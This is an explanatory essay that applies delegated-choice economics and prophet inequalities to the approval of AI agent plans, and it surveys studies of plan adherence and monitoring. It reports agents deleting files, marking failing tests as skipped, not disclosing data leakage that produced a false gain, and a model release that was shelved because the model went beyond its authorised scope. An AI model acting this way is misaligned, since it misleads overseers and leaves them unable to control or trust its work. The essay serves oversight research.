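# Approving AI Plans That Unfold Over Time: Delegated Choice, Execution Discretion and Staged Approval

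## Delegated project choice and the guarantee it gives

A common way to keep a person in charge of an AI system's work is to have the system propose a plan, which the person then accepts or rejects. The person usually knows less than the system about what else it could have proposed, and the two may rank the options differently. Economists have studied the same arrangement for decades as delegated choice, in settings involving managers, firms and regulators. They have shown that a person who can only accept or reject can still secure a fixed share of what she would have got by seeing every option and choosing for herself.

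In the economic models, a proposal is complete when the principal approves it, and she can check its value then. But an AI system that carries out a plan over days or weeks keeps making choices after approval. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on which steps of its proof assume that the proposal is complete.

The agent finds options and proposes one, and the overseer (the "principal" in the economics papers) accepts or rejects it. Suppose a company wants a warehouse in an unfamiliar city and asks a local property firm to find a site. The company's director is the overseer, and the firm is the agent. The firm earns a fee that she cannot vary with the site. A site is worth x to her and y to the firm, which has friends among the sellers. Three sites are on the market, with (x, y) values of (9, 2), (5, 6) and (1, 8). The director sees only the site that the firm proposes.

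If she accepts any site worth having, the firm brings her the third site, which is worth 1 to her. If she announces a minimum of 4, she gets the site worth 5. A minimum of 8 gets her the site worth 9, and a minimum of 10 gets her nothing. But she must set the minimum before she knows which sites exist.

An overseer's eligible set is the set of proposals she has committed in advance to accept. If it contains every proposal worth at least some fixed amount to her, she is using a threshold rule. The natural comparison is the first-best benchmark, which is what she would get if she saw all the agent's options and picked her favourite (here, 9).

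### Why the best rule turns away some good projects

In older models of delegation, dating from Bengt Holmström's work in the late 1970s, the agent picks a point on a scale, such as the size of a budget. Every point is feasible, but only the agent knows the state of the world. In Armstrong and Vickers's *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010), the agent instead picks from a few feasible projects, and only the agent knows which projects are feasible. The overseer can verify the payoffs of the chosen project but never learns what the alternatives were.

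Their working paper of the same title, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), describes a project by two numbers, u and v. The agent's payoff is u and the overseer's is v + αu, where α is the weight she gives to the agent's interests. If x is the overseer's payoff and y is the agent's, each project is a pair (x, y). The available projects are drawn independently from a known distribution of such pairs, and their number is also random. Before the agent learns anything, the overseer commits to a "permission set", which is another name for an eligible set. The agent then picks the permitted project with the highest y.

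Under the best permission set, the overseer permits a project exactly when its x is at least t(y), a bar set separately for each level of y. To see why, fix a level of y and suppose she permits a third of the projects at that level. The agent cares only about y, so how often it chooses a project at that level doesn't depend on which third she permits. She may as well permit the third with the highest x, since those projects are best for her.

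Armstrong and Vickers show that the overseer should set the bar for x above zero whenever the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, even though any project with x above zero is better for her than nothing. Raising the bar slightly above zero at some level of y loses her almost nothing directly, because the projects it excludes were worth almost nothing to her. But an agent that loses its favourite project this way may turn to another permitted project with a lower y, which on average is worth distinctly more than zero to her. She should therefore keep raising the bar until a project that just clears it is worth exactly what she would expect from the agent's next-best permitted project, counting zero when there is none.

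This reasoning is stronger at higher levels of y, because the agent then has more projects below its favourite to fall back on. The optimal bar therefore starts at zero for projects worth nothing to the agent and rises with y. The working paper solves the problem exactly for one case, in which x is uniform between −1 and 1, y is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of x, the overseer gives no weight to the agent's interests, and the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The bar is then t(y) = μy/(4 + μy). With four projects expected, a project worth 0.2 to the agent must be worth about 0.17 to the overseer, and one worth 1 to the agent must be worth 0.5 to her. As μ grows, the bar rises towards the highest possible x, so an agent with a great many options gets almost no discretion.

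Merger control prompted the model. In an invented example, a regulator wants the largest total gain to firms and consumers together, and a firm has two possible mergers. The first raises profits by 10 and costs consumers 3, for a total of 7. The second raises profits by 6 and gains consumers 4, for a total of 10. If the regulator clears any merger with a positive total, the firm proposes the first. If she clears only mergers that do not hurt consumers, the firm has to propose the second, so the total is higher even though her standard ignores profits. The drawback is that when the first merger is the only one possible, she blocks a gain of 7.

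### What share of the benchmark the overseer can secure

Armstrong and Vickers looked for the best rule, and finding it takes detailed knowledge of both parties' payoffs. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much an overseer loses by delegating, compared with the first-best benchmark. In their main model, the agent makes n independent draws from a known distribution of projects, and the overseer knows n. The payoffs x and y are non-negative and may be related in any way. The agent proposes one of its draws, and the overseer accepts it if it lies in her eligible set. Otherwise both get zero.

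Kleinberg and Kleinberg call this a single-proposal mechanism, and they show that it can reproduce the result of any more elaborate one. Suppose the overseer invites the agent to send a long report, a ranking or a coded message, and promises to respond by a fixed rule, however elaborate. Her rule allows a certain set of projects to be chosen, and the agent will steer towards its favourite among those in the set that it has found. She could get the same result by announcing that set as her eligible set.

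Rules that involve chance are an exception, though the known gains are small. Armstrong and Vickers give an example in which the agent draws two projects. Each is equally likely to be a first kind, with payoffs of x = 1 to the overseer and y = 0.5 to the agent, or a second kind, with x = 0.1 and y = 0.9. The best fixed rule accepts only the first kind and gives the overseer 0.75 on average. If she also accepts the second kind half the time, her average rises to 0.7625. The agent still proposes the first kind when it has one, because a certain 0.5 is better than a 50% chance of 0.9. Armstrong and Vickers remark that it is hard to imagine the overseer committing to a coin toss in practice.

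The bound on her loss comes from a result about gambling. A gambler sees n random values one at a time and knows the distribution of each in advance. He must either take the current value and stop or give it up for good. A prophet, who knows all the values from the start, takes the largest. A prophet inequality guarantees the gambler at least a certain share of the prophet's expected winnings. Krengel, Sucheston and Garling showed in the 1970s that the gambler can always secure half, and in 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn showed that a single fixed threshold is enough. The gambler sets the threshold so that at least one value has an even chance of exceeding it, and takes the first value that does. *Distributional Analysis* (2020) points out that this threshold stays the same if the values arrive in a different order, which is the property that matters for delegation.

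Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that the agent and the overseer together act like the gambler. Suppose the agent's n projects arrive in order of y, highest first. The agent proposes the eligible project with the highest y, which is the first eligible project to arrive. A gambler who saw the projects in that order and took the first one in the eligible set would get the same project. So any prophet inequality for a gambler who accepts the first value in a set fixed beforehand also guarantees the overseer a minimum share of the benchmark in expectation.

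The paper's Theorem 4 gives three guarantees, which differ in their assumptions about the two parties' payoffs and about what the overseer can see.

| Guaranteed share of the benchmark | Conditions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | x and y may depend on each other in any way | accept if x exceeds a fixed θ (for some distributions: if x is at least θ) |
| 1 − 1/e, about 0.632 | x and y are independent, and no single value of either has positive probability | accept if x exceeds a fixed θ |
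| (1 − 6/n) × 0.745 | as in the row above, and the overseer can also see y | accept if x exceeds a bar θ(y) that rises with y |

The third guarantee comes from a gambler who is choosy early on and lowers his standards as fewer values remain. Since a high y corresponds to an early arrival, the overseer should set a higher bar for projects that the agent likes a great deal. Armstrong and Vickers reach the same rising bar by a different argument. Because of the factor (1 − 6/n), the result is useful only for large n. It guarantees nothing at six draws or fewer and overtakes the second guarantee only at forty.

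The independence condition in the second and third rows is strong because it requires the agent's preferences to be unrelated to the overseer's, neither aligned nor opposed. Readers can easily miss this condition. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, an annotated reading list by Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), attaches the figure 1 − 1/e to "the i.i.d. case", in which all draws come independently from one distribution. But Kleinberg and Kleinberg's main model already assumes such draws, and in that model an agent whose preferences oppose the overseer's can limit her to a half. Only the first row applies to an overseer who has reason to worry about what the agent wants.

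### Why the half holds whatever the agent wants

The proof of the first guarantee starts with θ, the median of the highest of the n values of x, so that the highest value exceeds θ with probability one half. (If some single values have positive probability, an exact half may be impossible, and then either "above θ" or "at least θ" will work as the rule.) Let S be the sum, over all n draws, of each draw's expected excess over θ, counting the excess as zero when the draw falls short.

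The benchmark is at most θ + S, because the best draw is worth at most θ plus its own excess over θ, and that excess is at most the sum of all the draws' excesses.

With probability one half, at least one draw clears the bar. The agent then proposes an eligible project and the overseer gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to her average. The proof includes her excess over θ only when exactly one draw clears the bar, since the agent then has no choice about what to propose. For any given draw, the chance that none of the others clears the bar is at least one half, because that is the chance that no draw clears it. The draws are independent, so this chance doesn't depend on how good the given draw is. She therefore receives on average at least half of each draw's excess, or S/2 in total. Adding the two parts gives (θ + S)/2, which is at least half the benchmark.

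The agent's preferences matter only when two or more draws are eligible, and in those cases the proof counts only θ toward the principal's payoff. The guarantee therefore holds even if the agent always picks the eligible project that is worst for her. For the same reason, the rule requires no knowledge of y. The draws must be independent but can come from different distributions, as in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's example of a team of n employees who each contribute one idea.

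In general, no rule can guarantee more than half the benchmark. *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set of Samples* (2018) illustrates this with a gambler who is offered two values in turn. The first is always 1. The second is 1/ε with a tiny probability ε, and otherwise zero. The gambler averages 1 whether he takes the first or waits for the second, while the prophet averages 2 − ε. Kleinberg and Kleinberg construct a similar example for an overseer. Nearly every project is worth about 1 to her and a lot to the agent. A very rare kind is worth a huge amount H to her and little to the agent, and the chance that the agent finds one is about 1/H. If she accepts ordinary projects, the agent always has one to propose and she gets about 1. If she refuses them, she gets H with probability about 1/H, so she again averages about 1. The benchmark is close to 2, and accepting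 only some of the ordinary projects does not help once n is large.

Later work extends the guarantee to agents that propose a bundle of items. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (2026) proves the one-half guarantee when the permitted bundles form a matroid, a class of constraints that includes "at most k items". The agent's values may again depend on the overseer's in any way. The share is smaller under looser constraints. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026) reports an earlier mechanism that secures 0.1098 of the benchmark when the only condition is that removing items from a permitted bundle leaves a permitted bundle. A gambler facing the same constraints cannot secure any constant share, so the overseer does better than the gambler in this more general setting.

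### Two draws and a hostile agent

This numerical example applies the theorem but comes from none of the papers. Suppose the agent makes two draws, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent always prefers the project that is worse for the overseer, as it would if y = 2 − x.

The benchmark is the average of the larger of two uniform draws, 2/3 or 0.667. If the overseer accepts everything, the agent proposes the smaller draw and she averages 1/3, which is 50% of the benchmark. For the median rule she needs a θ that both draws fall below half the time, so θ² = 1/2 and θ is about 0.707. There are three cases:

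- Neither draw clears the bar. This has probability 0.5, and she gets nothing.
- Exactly one draw clears it. This has probability 0.414, and the project is worth 0.854 on average.
- Both draws clear it. This has probability 0.086, and the agent proposes the worse one, worth 0.805 on average.

Together these come to about 0.423, or 63% of the benchmark. With a perfectly loyal agent, one that always proposed the better draw, the same rule would give her 0.431. The difference between the worst agent and the best is less than 0.01, because the agent has a real choice in only one case out of twelve. In exchange for this protection, she rejects everything half the time.

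The proof uses the median as the threshold, but the median is seldom the best threshold for a particular case. Against this hostile agent, the best threshold is about 0.414, which earns the overseer 0.552, or 83% of the benchmark. But she can find that threshold only if she knows exactly what the agent wants, which she doesn't need to know to use the median.

### What the guarantee assumes

The first condition is that the overseer can bind herself to a decision she may later not want to take. In the example, she has promised to reject a project worth 0.6, but when one arrives and the alternative is nothing, she would rather have it. Armstrong and Vickers make the same point about their permission set. An agent that expects her to give way will ignore the bar, which puts her back at 0.333.

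She must also know how hard the agent has searched, since the median of the best draw depends on n. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing this matters more to her than knowing how good a proposal is for the agent. The two-draw example supports their conclusion, because if she wrongly believes that the agent has made ten draws, she sets the bar at 0.933 and averages 0.125, or 19% of the benchmark. The guarantee still holds if the agent chooses how hard to search, provided that she knows what drives the choice. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also study a model with a public list of options, each of which is feasible with a known probability p and costs the agent a known amount c to investigate. A threshold on x − c/p, instead of x, then secures half of what she could have achieved by searching herself, net of the costs. If there is also a limit on how many options anyone can investigate, the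 proven share falls to about 0.316.

Knowing n helps the overseer little unless she also knows something about how x is distributed, because any fixed threshold is far too high for some distributions and far too low for others. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that with a single agent, no rule can approximate the benchmark without such knowledge. But a little is enough. *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set of Samples* proves that a gambler who has seen one past sample from each distribution can get half the benchmark by using the highest sample as his threshold. The paper does not extend this result to delegation, but it carries over when all draws come from one continuous distribution. If the n past values and n new ones are ranked together, the top value is new half the time. In those cases, the overseer gets at least the lowest new value that beats every past value.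 That value's rank is, in distribution, at least as good as the best new value's rank over all cases, so she keeps at least half the benchmark. In the two-draw example, against the hostile agent, she would average 0.367, or 55% of the benchmark.

There are two further assumptions about the agent. First, the agent's options must not depend on the rule. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) describes it as standard in this literature that the overseer does not control which options are available or how many there are. Second, the agent must prefer an accepted project to none. If y can be zero, the agent may lose nothing by staying silent, and *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* notes that no guarantee is possible when such ties are broken against the overseer.

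The last assumption is that the overseer can verify a proposal's value when the agent presents it. For the one-half guarantee, she needs to verify only x, and only for the proposed project. More inspection could help in principle. If she knew that the agent had exactly two projects, she could demand to see both and choose the better one. Armstrong and Vickers set this possibility aside because she rarely knows how many projects the agent has, and because an agent might invent a second, slightly worse project to satisfy her. But she must be able to verify x, because otherwise she cannot apply a threshold to it.

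The director can verify a project's value without foreseeing how it turns out. In a footnote, Armstrong and Vickers explain that the two sides need only have the same information about the project at the moment of choice: "The actual outcome of the project could still be uncertain at this point". Payoffs are then expected values. For example, if a warehouse site may flood and the director and the property firm both know the odds, x is the site's value averaged over wet and dry years, and the theorem applies to that average unchanged. The footnote covers uncertainty due to chance, but not uncertainty due to the firm's later decisions. If the firm also decides how high to build the flood wall after she approves the site, the value she approves depends on a choice the firm has yet to make.

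## What an approved AI plan leaves to the agent

The firm makes a single decision about the height of the flood wall. An AI agent that spends a weekend on a task makes many decisions after approval, and the later ones depend on what it finds along the way. A complete account of how it will act is therefore a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation that may arise during execution.

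The overseer reads a plan text of perhaps a dozen lines, which is too short to spell out a full policy, so many different policies would count as carrying it out. Suppose the director's AI agent proposes to move the company's stock records to a new system over a weekend. Its plan has four steps: copy the records, test the copy, switch the warehouse over, and clear out old files. The plan would let the agent test every record and keep a backup of the old system, test a sample and keep the backup, or test a sample and delete the backup as an old file.

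They are worth very different amounts to her. Suppose a move without trouble is worth 10 to her, and there is a 20% chance that copying damages some records. A full test always finds the damage, and the agent then repairs it with no loss to her. A test of a sample misses it half the time. Undetected damage reduces the move's value to her by 20 if there is a backup and by 120 if there is none. The expected value is then 10 with the full test, 8 with the sample test and a backup, and −2 with the sample test and no backup.

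The plan's face value is what it is worth to her if the agent carries it out as the text suggests. Most people who read "test the copy" will picture a proper test, so the face value is 10. The plan's guaranteed value is what it is worth under the worst execution that its approved terms allow, which is −2. In symbols, let Π be the set of policies that count as carrying out the text, let π₀ be the policy that the text suggests, and let X(π) be the overseer's expected value under policy π. The face value is X(π₀), and the guaranteed value is the minimum of X(π) over all π in Π. (These two terms and the example come from none of the published papers.)

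For an atomic project, Π has only one member, so the face value and the guaranteed value are equal. Adding a condition to the text can only remove policies from Π, so it cannot lower the guaranteed value as long as some policy remains. Adding "keep the backup until Friday" to the plan removes the worst policy, which raises the guaranteed value from −2 to 8 and leaves the face value at 10.

Taking the worst case is cautious, but it understates what the director will get from a loyal agent. She could average over the policies instead, but only if she knew how the agent chooses among them. The one-half guarantee was attractive because it didn't require her to know this. She can't apply a threshold on x until she decides which of these numbers x stands for.

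The guaranteed value is also a lower bound only while the agent follows a policy in Π. An agent that skips the test is outside Π, and the approver's loss may then be larger than the plan's text allows. Execution discretion is the agent's choice among the policies in Π, and a violation is any action outside Π. Most of the experiments on AI agents count violations.

### When a course of action counts as a single act

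Long duration does not by itself stop a plan from being atomic. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, has a precise account of when it does. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh wanted a learning system to be able to choose an extended course of action, such as walking to a door, in the same way that it chooses a single movement. They called such a course of action an option and gave it three parts:

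- a starting condition, which is the set of situations in which the option is available;
- a policy, which governs what the system does while the option is running;
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability, in each situation, that the option ends there.

A cleaning robot might have an option called "recharge". The robot can start it whenever the battery is below 30%, its policy gives the next movement for each location, and it ends when the robot touches the charger. The trip may take one minute or ten, and someone may move a chair into the way. But a designer who knows the starting situation, the policy, the stopping condition and the odds of each disturbance can calculate the probability of every possible trip. From these, the designer can work out in advance the expected reward during the trip and the probabilities of where and when it will end. A planner needs only that expected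 reward and those ending probabilities to compare "recharge" with a single movement.

The calculation fails if the policy is left open, because each starting situation then has a range of expected rewards, depending on which policy the agent follows, instead of a single value. An open stopping condition has the same effect, since the results also depend on when the agent stops.

The weekend move is therefore atomic if the plan fixes the full test, the repair, the backup and the point at which the agent must stop, even though it would still take two days and depend on luck. A fixed policy can also have any number of branches, as long as it specifies in advance what happens on each one. But a one-line plan that takes a minute to carry out may be far from atomic.

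An AI agent already has a fixed policy, in the sense that its model's weights do not change during the weekend and, together with its instructions, determine how likely it is to take each action. But the director can't read that policy off the weights, and she needs to know something about it to establish the plan's value when the agent presents it. Past runs can help. If the same agent has done the same kind of job many times, its average result is a fair estimate of the next one. The estimate becomes less reliable when the job is new, the developer replaces the model, or the agent has reasons to act differently this time.

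### Separating chance from discretion

Chance is whatever can still vary once the agent's policy is fixed. In the weekend example, the records could be damaged under any policy, so the damage is chance, and the director can average over it as she did with the flood risk. How thoroughly the agent looks for damage depends on its policy, so that is discretion.

Whether the agent's discretion matters often depends on chance. If the copying goes well, as it does four times in five, all three policies give the director exactly 10. Even the worst of them leads to unnoticed damage on only one weekend in ten. She can therefore infer little from a good result about which policy the agent followed.

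Variation inside the agent is harder to classify. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, ran the same agents twice on the same software faults with the same settings. Depending on the model, between 12% and 20% of the faults had a different outcome the second time. The director can treat this kind of variation as chance if it is unrelated to the agent's preferences, but otherwise averaging over past runs may mislead her.

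### Where a plan leaves choices open

The most common gap is a step that the plan states too loosely. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of instructions for running software systems, counts an instruction as underspecified when it doesn't state the correct operation, object or scope. "Clear out old files", for example, doesn't specify which files. In a test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents destroyed a file called .env.old, and files with such names often hold passwords and settings.

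A sentence stating what an agent has authority to do can greatly reduce the actions it takes without being asked. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks and roughly 7,500 runs. When the experimenters removed that sentence, the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey interprets this to mean that the agent was responding to the sentence and had not worked out the limits from the task.

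Other choices depend on what the agent finds. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that finds incomplete records while analysing data. If it drops them, the analysis describes a different population. A plan to "analyse the survey" does not cover this case, and whoever approved it may never have considered it. Sun and colleagues point out that such a choice can be reasonable and still be one the user should check.

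After a failure, the agent may change the plan itself. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which the agent gets full access to its tools once the user approves a plan. If the agent runs into an unexpected test failure or a conflict between software packages, it can call its planning component again for a revised plan. Some apparent workarounds also change the method. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, an experiment failed and the agent fell back on running the problems one after another, which changed the random seed for each problem and therefore the design of the experiment.

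The agent also chooses which tools and sub-agents to use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user whose agent made a separate language model call for each of 50 items when a simple table lookup would have worked. Other users complained that agents started unnecessary sub-agents or gave them too many permissions.

Finally, the agent usually decides when the task is finished. One user in Mittal and colleagues' collection asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large programming projects, has a failure label for agents that declare the work too big and submit only part of it. Its reviewers must distinguish an agent that postpones some of the work from one that has dropped it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites an experiment that showed the opposite problem, in which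 agents resumed editing after declaring the task done.

Loose steps, unforeseen branches, replanning and the choice of tools all leave a plan's policy open. A vague finish leaves its stopping condition open.

### How closely agents follow a standard plan

The most detailed measurements concern plans that neither the agent nor a user wrote. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. Its standing instructions set out a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Nothing enforces the plan. The study examined 21,120 runs on real software faults, using four language models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small). It compared eight settings, including the standard plan, no plan, plans with a phase added or removed,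 and a reminder of the plan every five steps.

They scored each run on three measures between 0 and 1:

- Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once.
- Order compliance is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Phase fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does things that the plan does not mention.

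The overall score is the cube root of the product of the phase, order and fidelity scores. For example, an agent that finds the code, patches it and submits, without reproducing the fault or validating the patch, scores 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall.

These measures record whether and when each phase took place, but not how well the agent carried it out. In the weekend example, all three policies copy, test, switch and clear out in the planned order, so all three would score a perfect 1, including the one worth −2 to the director. A high score is evidence that the agent did not skip or reorder phases, but it doesn't show how the agent used its discretion.

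The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added a lot that wasn't in the plan. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing (its fidelity was 0.99) but often skipped or reordered phases. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test on easy faults and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, where the tasks are harder and less likely to have appeared in the models' training data.

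Liu and colleagues then built LIVEPLAN, which corrects SWE-agent during a run. Before a proposed action runs, a monitor checks the run so far against fixed rules. It counts three things as plan violations: patching before finding the fault, finishing without a patch, and submitting without validating. If the monitor detects a violation or an endless loop, it blocks the action and returns advice, some of it from a stronger language model. After five blocks in a row, it lets the agent proceed. For milder problems, such as a long stay in one phase, it adds advice without blocking the action. The study covers 7,752 runs on two sets of tasks.

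| Model running the agent | Tasks | Runs in which the monitor saw a plan violation | Solved without LIVEPLAN | Solved with LIVEPLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | SWE-bench Pro | 80.7% | 21.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-bench Pro | 43.9% | 13.2% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 1.9% | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SWE-bench Verified | 28.2% | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 7.7% | 37.8% | 48.4% |
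| MiniMax-M2.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2% | 74.2% | 79.2% |

Plan violations ranged from very common to rare, depending on the model and the tasks. Correction reduced the more serious problems but did not eliminate them. On SWE-bench Pro, 55.6% of uncorrected runs contained a violation or a loop, compared with 34.4% of corrected runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the share fell from 40.3% to 13.7%. All three models are well behind the strongest ones of autumn 2026, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

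Better adherence does not account for all of the improvement. MiniMax-M2.5 almost never violated the plan on SWE-bench Pro, yet it solved 5.5 percentage points more tasks with LIVEPLAN. The monitor also interrupted loops and moved agents on from long searches, and the advice often came from a more capable model.

### Departures that helped and departures that harmed

In both studies, "success" means that a patch resolved the fault on a benchmark. The researchers had no user whose wishes they could consult, so success is only a rough stand-in for x.

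Some departures from the plan clearly did harm. In *From Plan to Action*, one agent went straight from finding the code to patching it and submitted a patch that did not fix the fault. Across all runs, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely when they succeeded than when they failed. The difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5 mini, and for GPT-5 mini it was in the opposite direction.

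Other departures from the plan helped. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests, which the plan did not mention, and Liu and colleagues consider this good practice. In the LIVEPLAN study, some successful runs had lower fidelity because the advisor had suggested extra tests.

Following the plan could also cause the agent to fail. Each of the four models in *From Plan to Action* solved between 11 and 34 faults without a plan that it had failed to solve with one. Much of this was luck, but between 4 and 16 faults per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for variation between runs. A common cause was that the plan required a test that reproduced the fault, and the agent wrote a wrong test and then spent the run trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though Liu and colleagues caution that the model may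 have seen some of these patches in training.

A more detailed plan does not solve this problem. The LIVEPLAN study tested a rival method in which a stronger model reads a finished run and writes a new plan, and the agent then starts again. With DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2.5, this method did worse than no intervention. In one run, the new plan directed the agent to a file that did not exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it. The agent had fixed the same fault earlier without the new plan.

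Useful and harmful departures from a plan can look alike to an overseer reading the record of a run. Skipping the reproduction test helped some runs and harmed others. LIVEPLAN turned failure into success in 72 runs that had involved a plan violation. The violation disappeared in only 37 of them, and the other 35 succeeded even though it remained.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

When an agent writes its own plan, the plan may be bad, the execution may depart from it, or both. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for telling these cases apart, with GPA standing for Goal, Plan and Action. Separate language-model judges assess whether the result meets the user's goal, whether the plan was a good way to reach it, and whether the actions followed the plan. Further judges assess the choice and use of tools, logical consistency and wasted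 effort. An agent can score well on plan adherence and badly on plan quality if it faithfully carries out a plan that does not answer the request.

Jia and colleagues tested the judges on records of a web research agent in which experts had marked the errors. The 59 records contained 281 errors of all kinds, and the judges caught 267 of them. These figures measure how well the judges find errors, but we can't infer from them how often agents depart from plans.

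The framework's adherence judge compares each action with the planned "or replanned" step, so an agent that rewrites its plan halfway and then follows the new version can get full marks. That is sensible for debugging an agent, but an overseer who approved the first version needs the actions compared with the version she read. She also needs to see the plan. Jia and colleagues could not use the plan judges on two further sets of records, 31 from a coding agent and 17 from a commercial data agent made by Snowflake, because neither set showed the agent's plan.

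It can be right for an agent to revise a plan during execution. In *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a plan, carries it out, and then looks for the earliest step at which the evidence from execution contradicts the plan. It keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. In one travel task, a restaurant search failed and the agent produced an invalid itinerary, which it then repaired from the failed search onward.

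On travel planning, shopping and general research questions, this method beat a basic agent that plans only one step at a time, with all five language models tested. The gains were often modest when the agent had to judge for itself which requirements it had missed. With Claude Opus 4.6, success on the shopping tasks rose from 50.8% to 55.8%. When the benchmark's own checker named the unmet requirements, success rose to 98.3%. Zhang and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound, since no such checker exists in ordinary use. The comparison suggests that the agent could usually repair a plan once it knew which requirements were unmet, but had more trouble identifying them itself.

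### Plans that a person approved

Much less is known about how often agents depart from plans that a person has read and accepted. The closest evidence comes from Mittal and colleagues, who collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out complaints about how an agent had carried out a task, and found 6,623 in 4,367 posts. Of these complaints, 763 (11.5%) were about departures from the expected course of execution, such as from a plan the agent had agreed on with the user or shown them. One paraphrased post reads, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

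The 11.5% is a share of complaints, not the share of approved plans that agents abandon, and it may not show which failures are common. Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users descriptions of five kinds of failure and asked which they had experienced. The ranking of failures by how many users had experienced them was unrelated to the ranking on Reddit. Users also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so complaints may miss some of the departures that matter most.

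Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of complaints. Complaints about agents that ran too long, used too many resources or stopped too early became more frequent. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users now give them larger tasks. If so, complaints have partly shifted from departures from the plan to choices the plan leaves to the agent.

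The action executed may differ from the one a person approved even when the agent never chose to depart from the plan. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes a classification of six ways the software around an agent can cause this.

AgentMonBench, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests whether a monitoring model can find the decisions in an agent's work that a user would want to check. One part uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor receives only the part of the session before the objection. The best of the eight models tested scored 0.52 out of 1 for naming the decision at issue.

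Another part of the benchmark shows how much room a task description can leave the agent, even when it comes with tests. In each of 100 software projects, the researchers made five changes that contradicted the project's documentation, such as replacing an exact comparison of answers with a looser one. All 500 changes passed the existing tests. Because the researchers made these changes on purpose, the result doesn't measure how often agents do the same. But an overseer who approves a plan to "write the program and make the tests pass" has approved all of these versions, unless the plan also requires the program to match its documentation.

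Sun and colleagues also followed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through five research tasks based on problems from real projects. In one, validation examples got into the training data and produced a false gain. In another, the new method beat the old one after getting a larger search budget. A user who believed either result would have drawn a false conclusion. Codex did not disclose the key issue in any of the five cases on its own, but disclosed it in all five when a review step was added. These cases show that a departure from the plan can harm the user by making the result look better, though five selected cases can't establish a rate.

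OpenAI has also acted on evidence of this kind. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that on 28 September 2026 the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Rai gives no figures for how often either happened. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". OpenAI announced no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian summary of Reuters's report.

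Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "lazy" behaviour when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy and better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it was worse than its predecessor at staying within scope. In the LIVEPLAN experiments, the model that solved the most tasks also violated the plan least, but the Astra case is a reason not to expect that pattern to hold as models improve.

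## What happens to the guarantee when the agent decides during execution

A threshold rule compares one number per plan with a fixed bar. An atomic project has only one candidate for that number, but the weekend move had a face value of 10 and a guaranteed value of −2. A third candidate is the plan's predicted value, which is what it is worth to the overseer under the policy the agent will really follow. Suppose the director knows from experience that the agent tests every record half the time. When it tests only a sample, it deletes the backup half the time unless the plan forbids it. With three invented plans on offer, the values to her are:

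| Plan | Face value | Predicted value | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend move as first written | 10 | 6.5 | −2 |
| Weekend move, keeping the backup until Friday | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Move this year's records only, with every step fixed | 5 | 5 | 5 |

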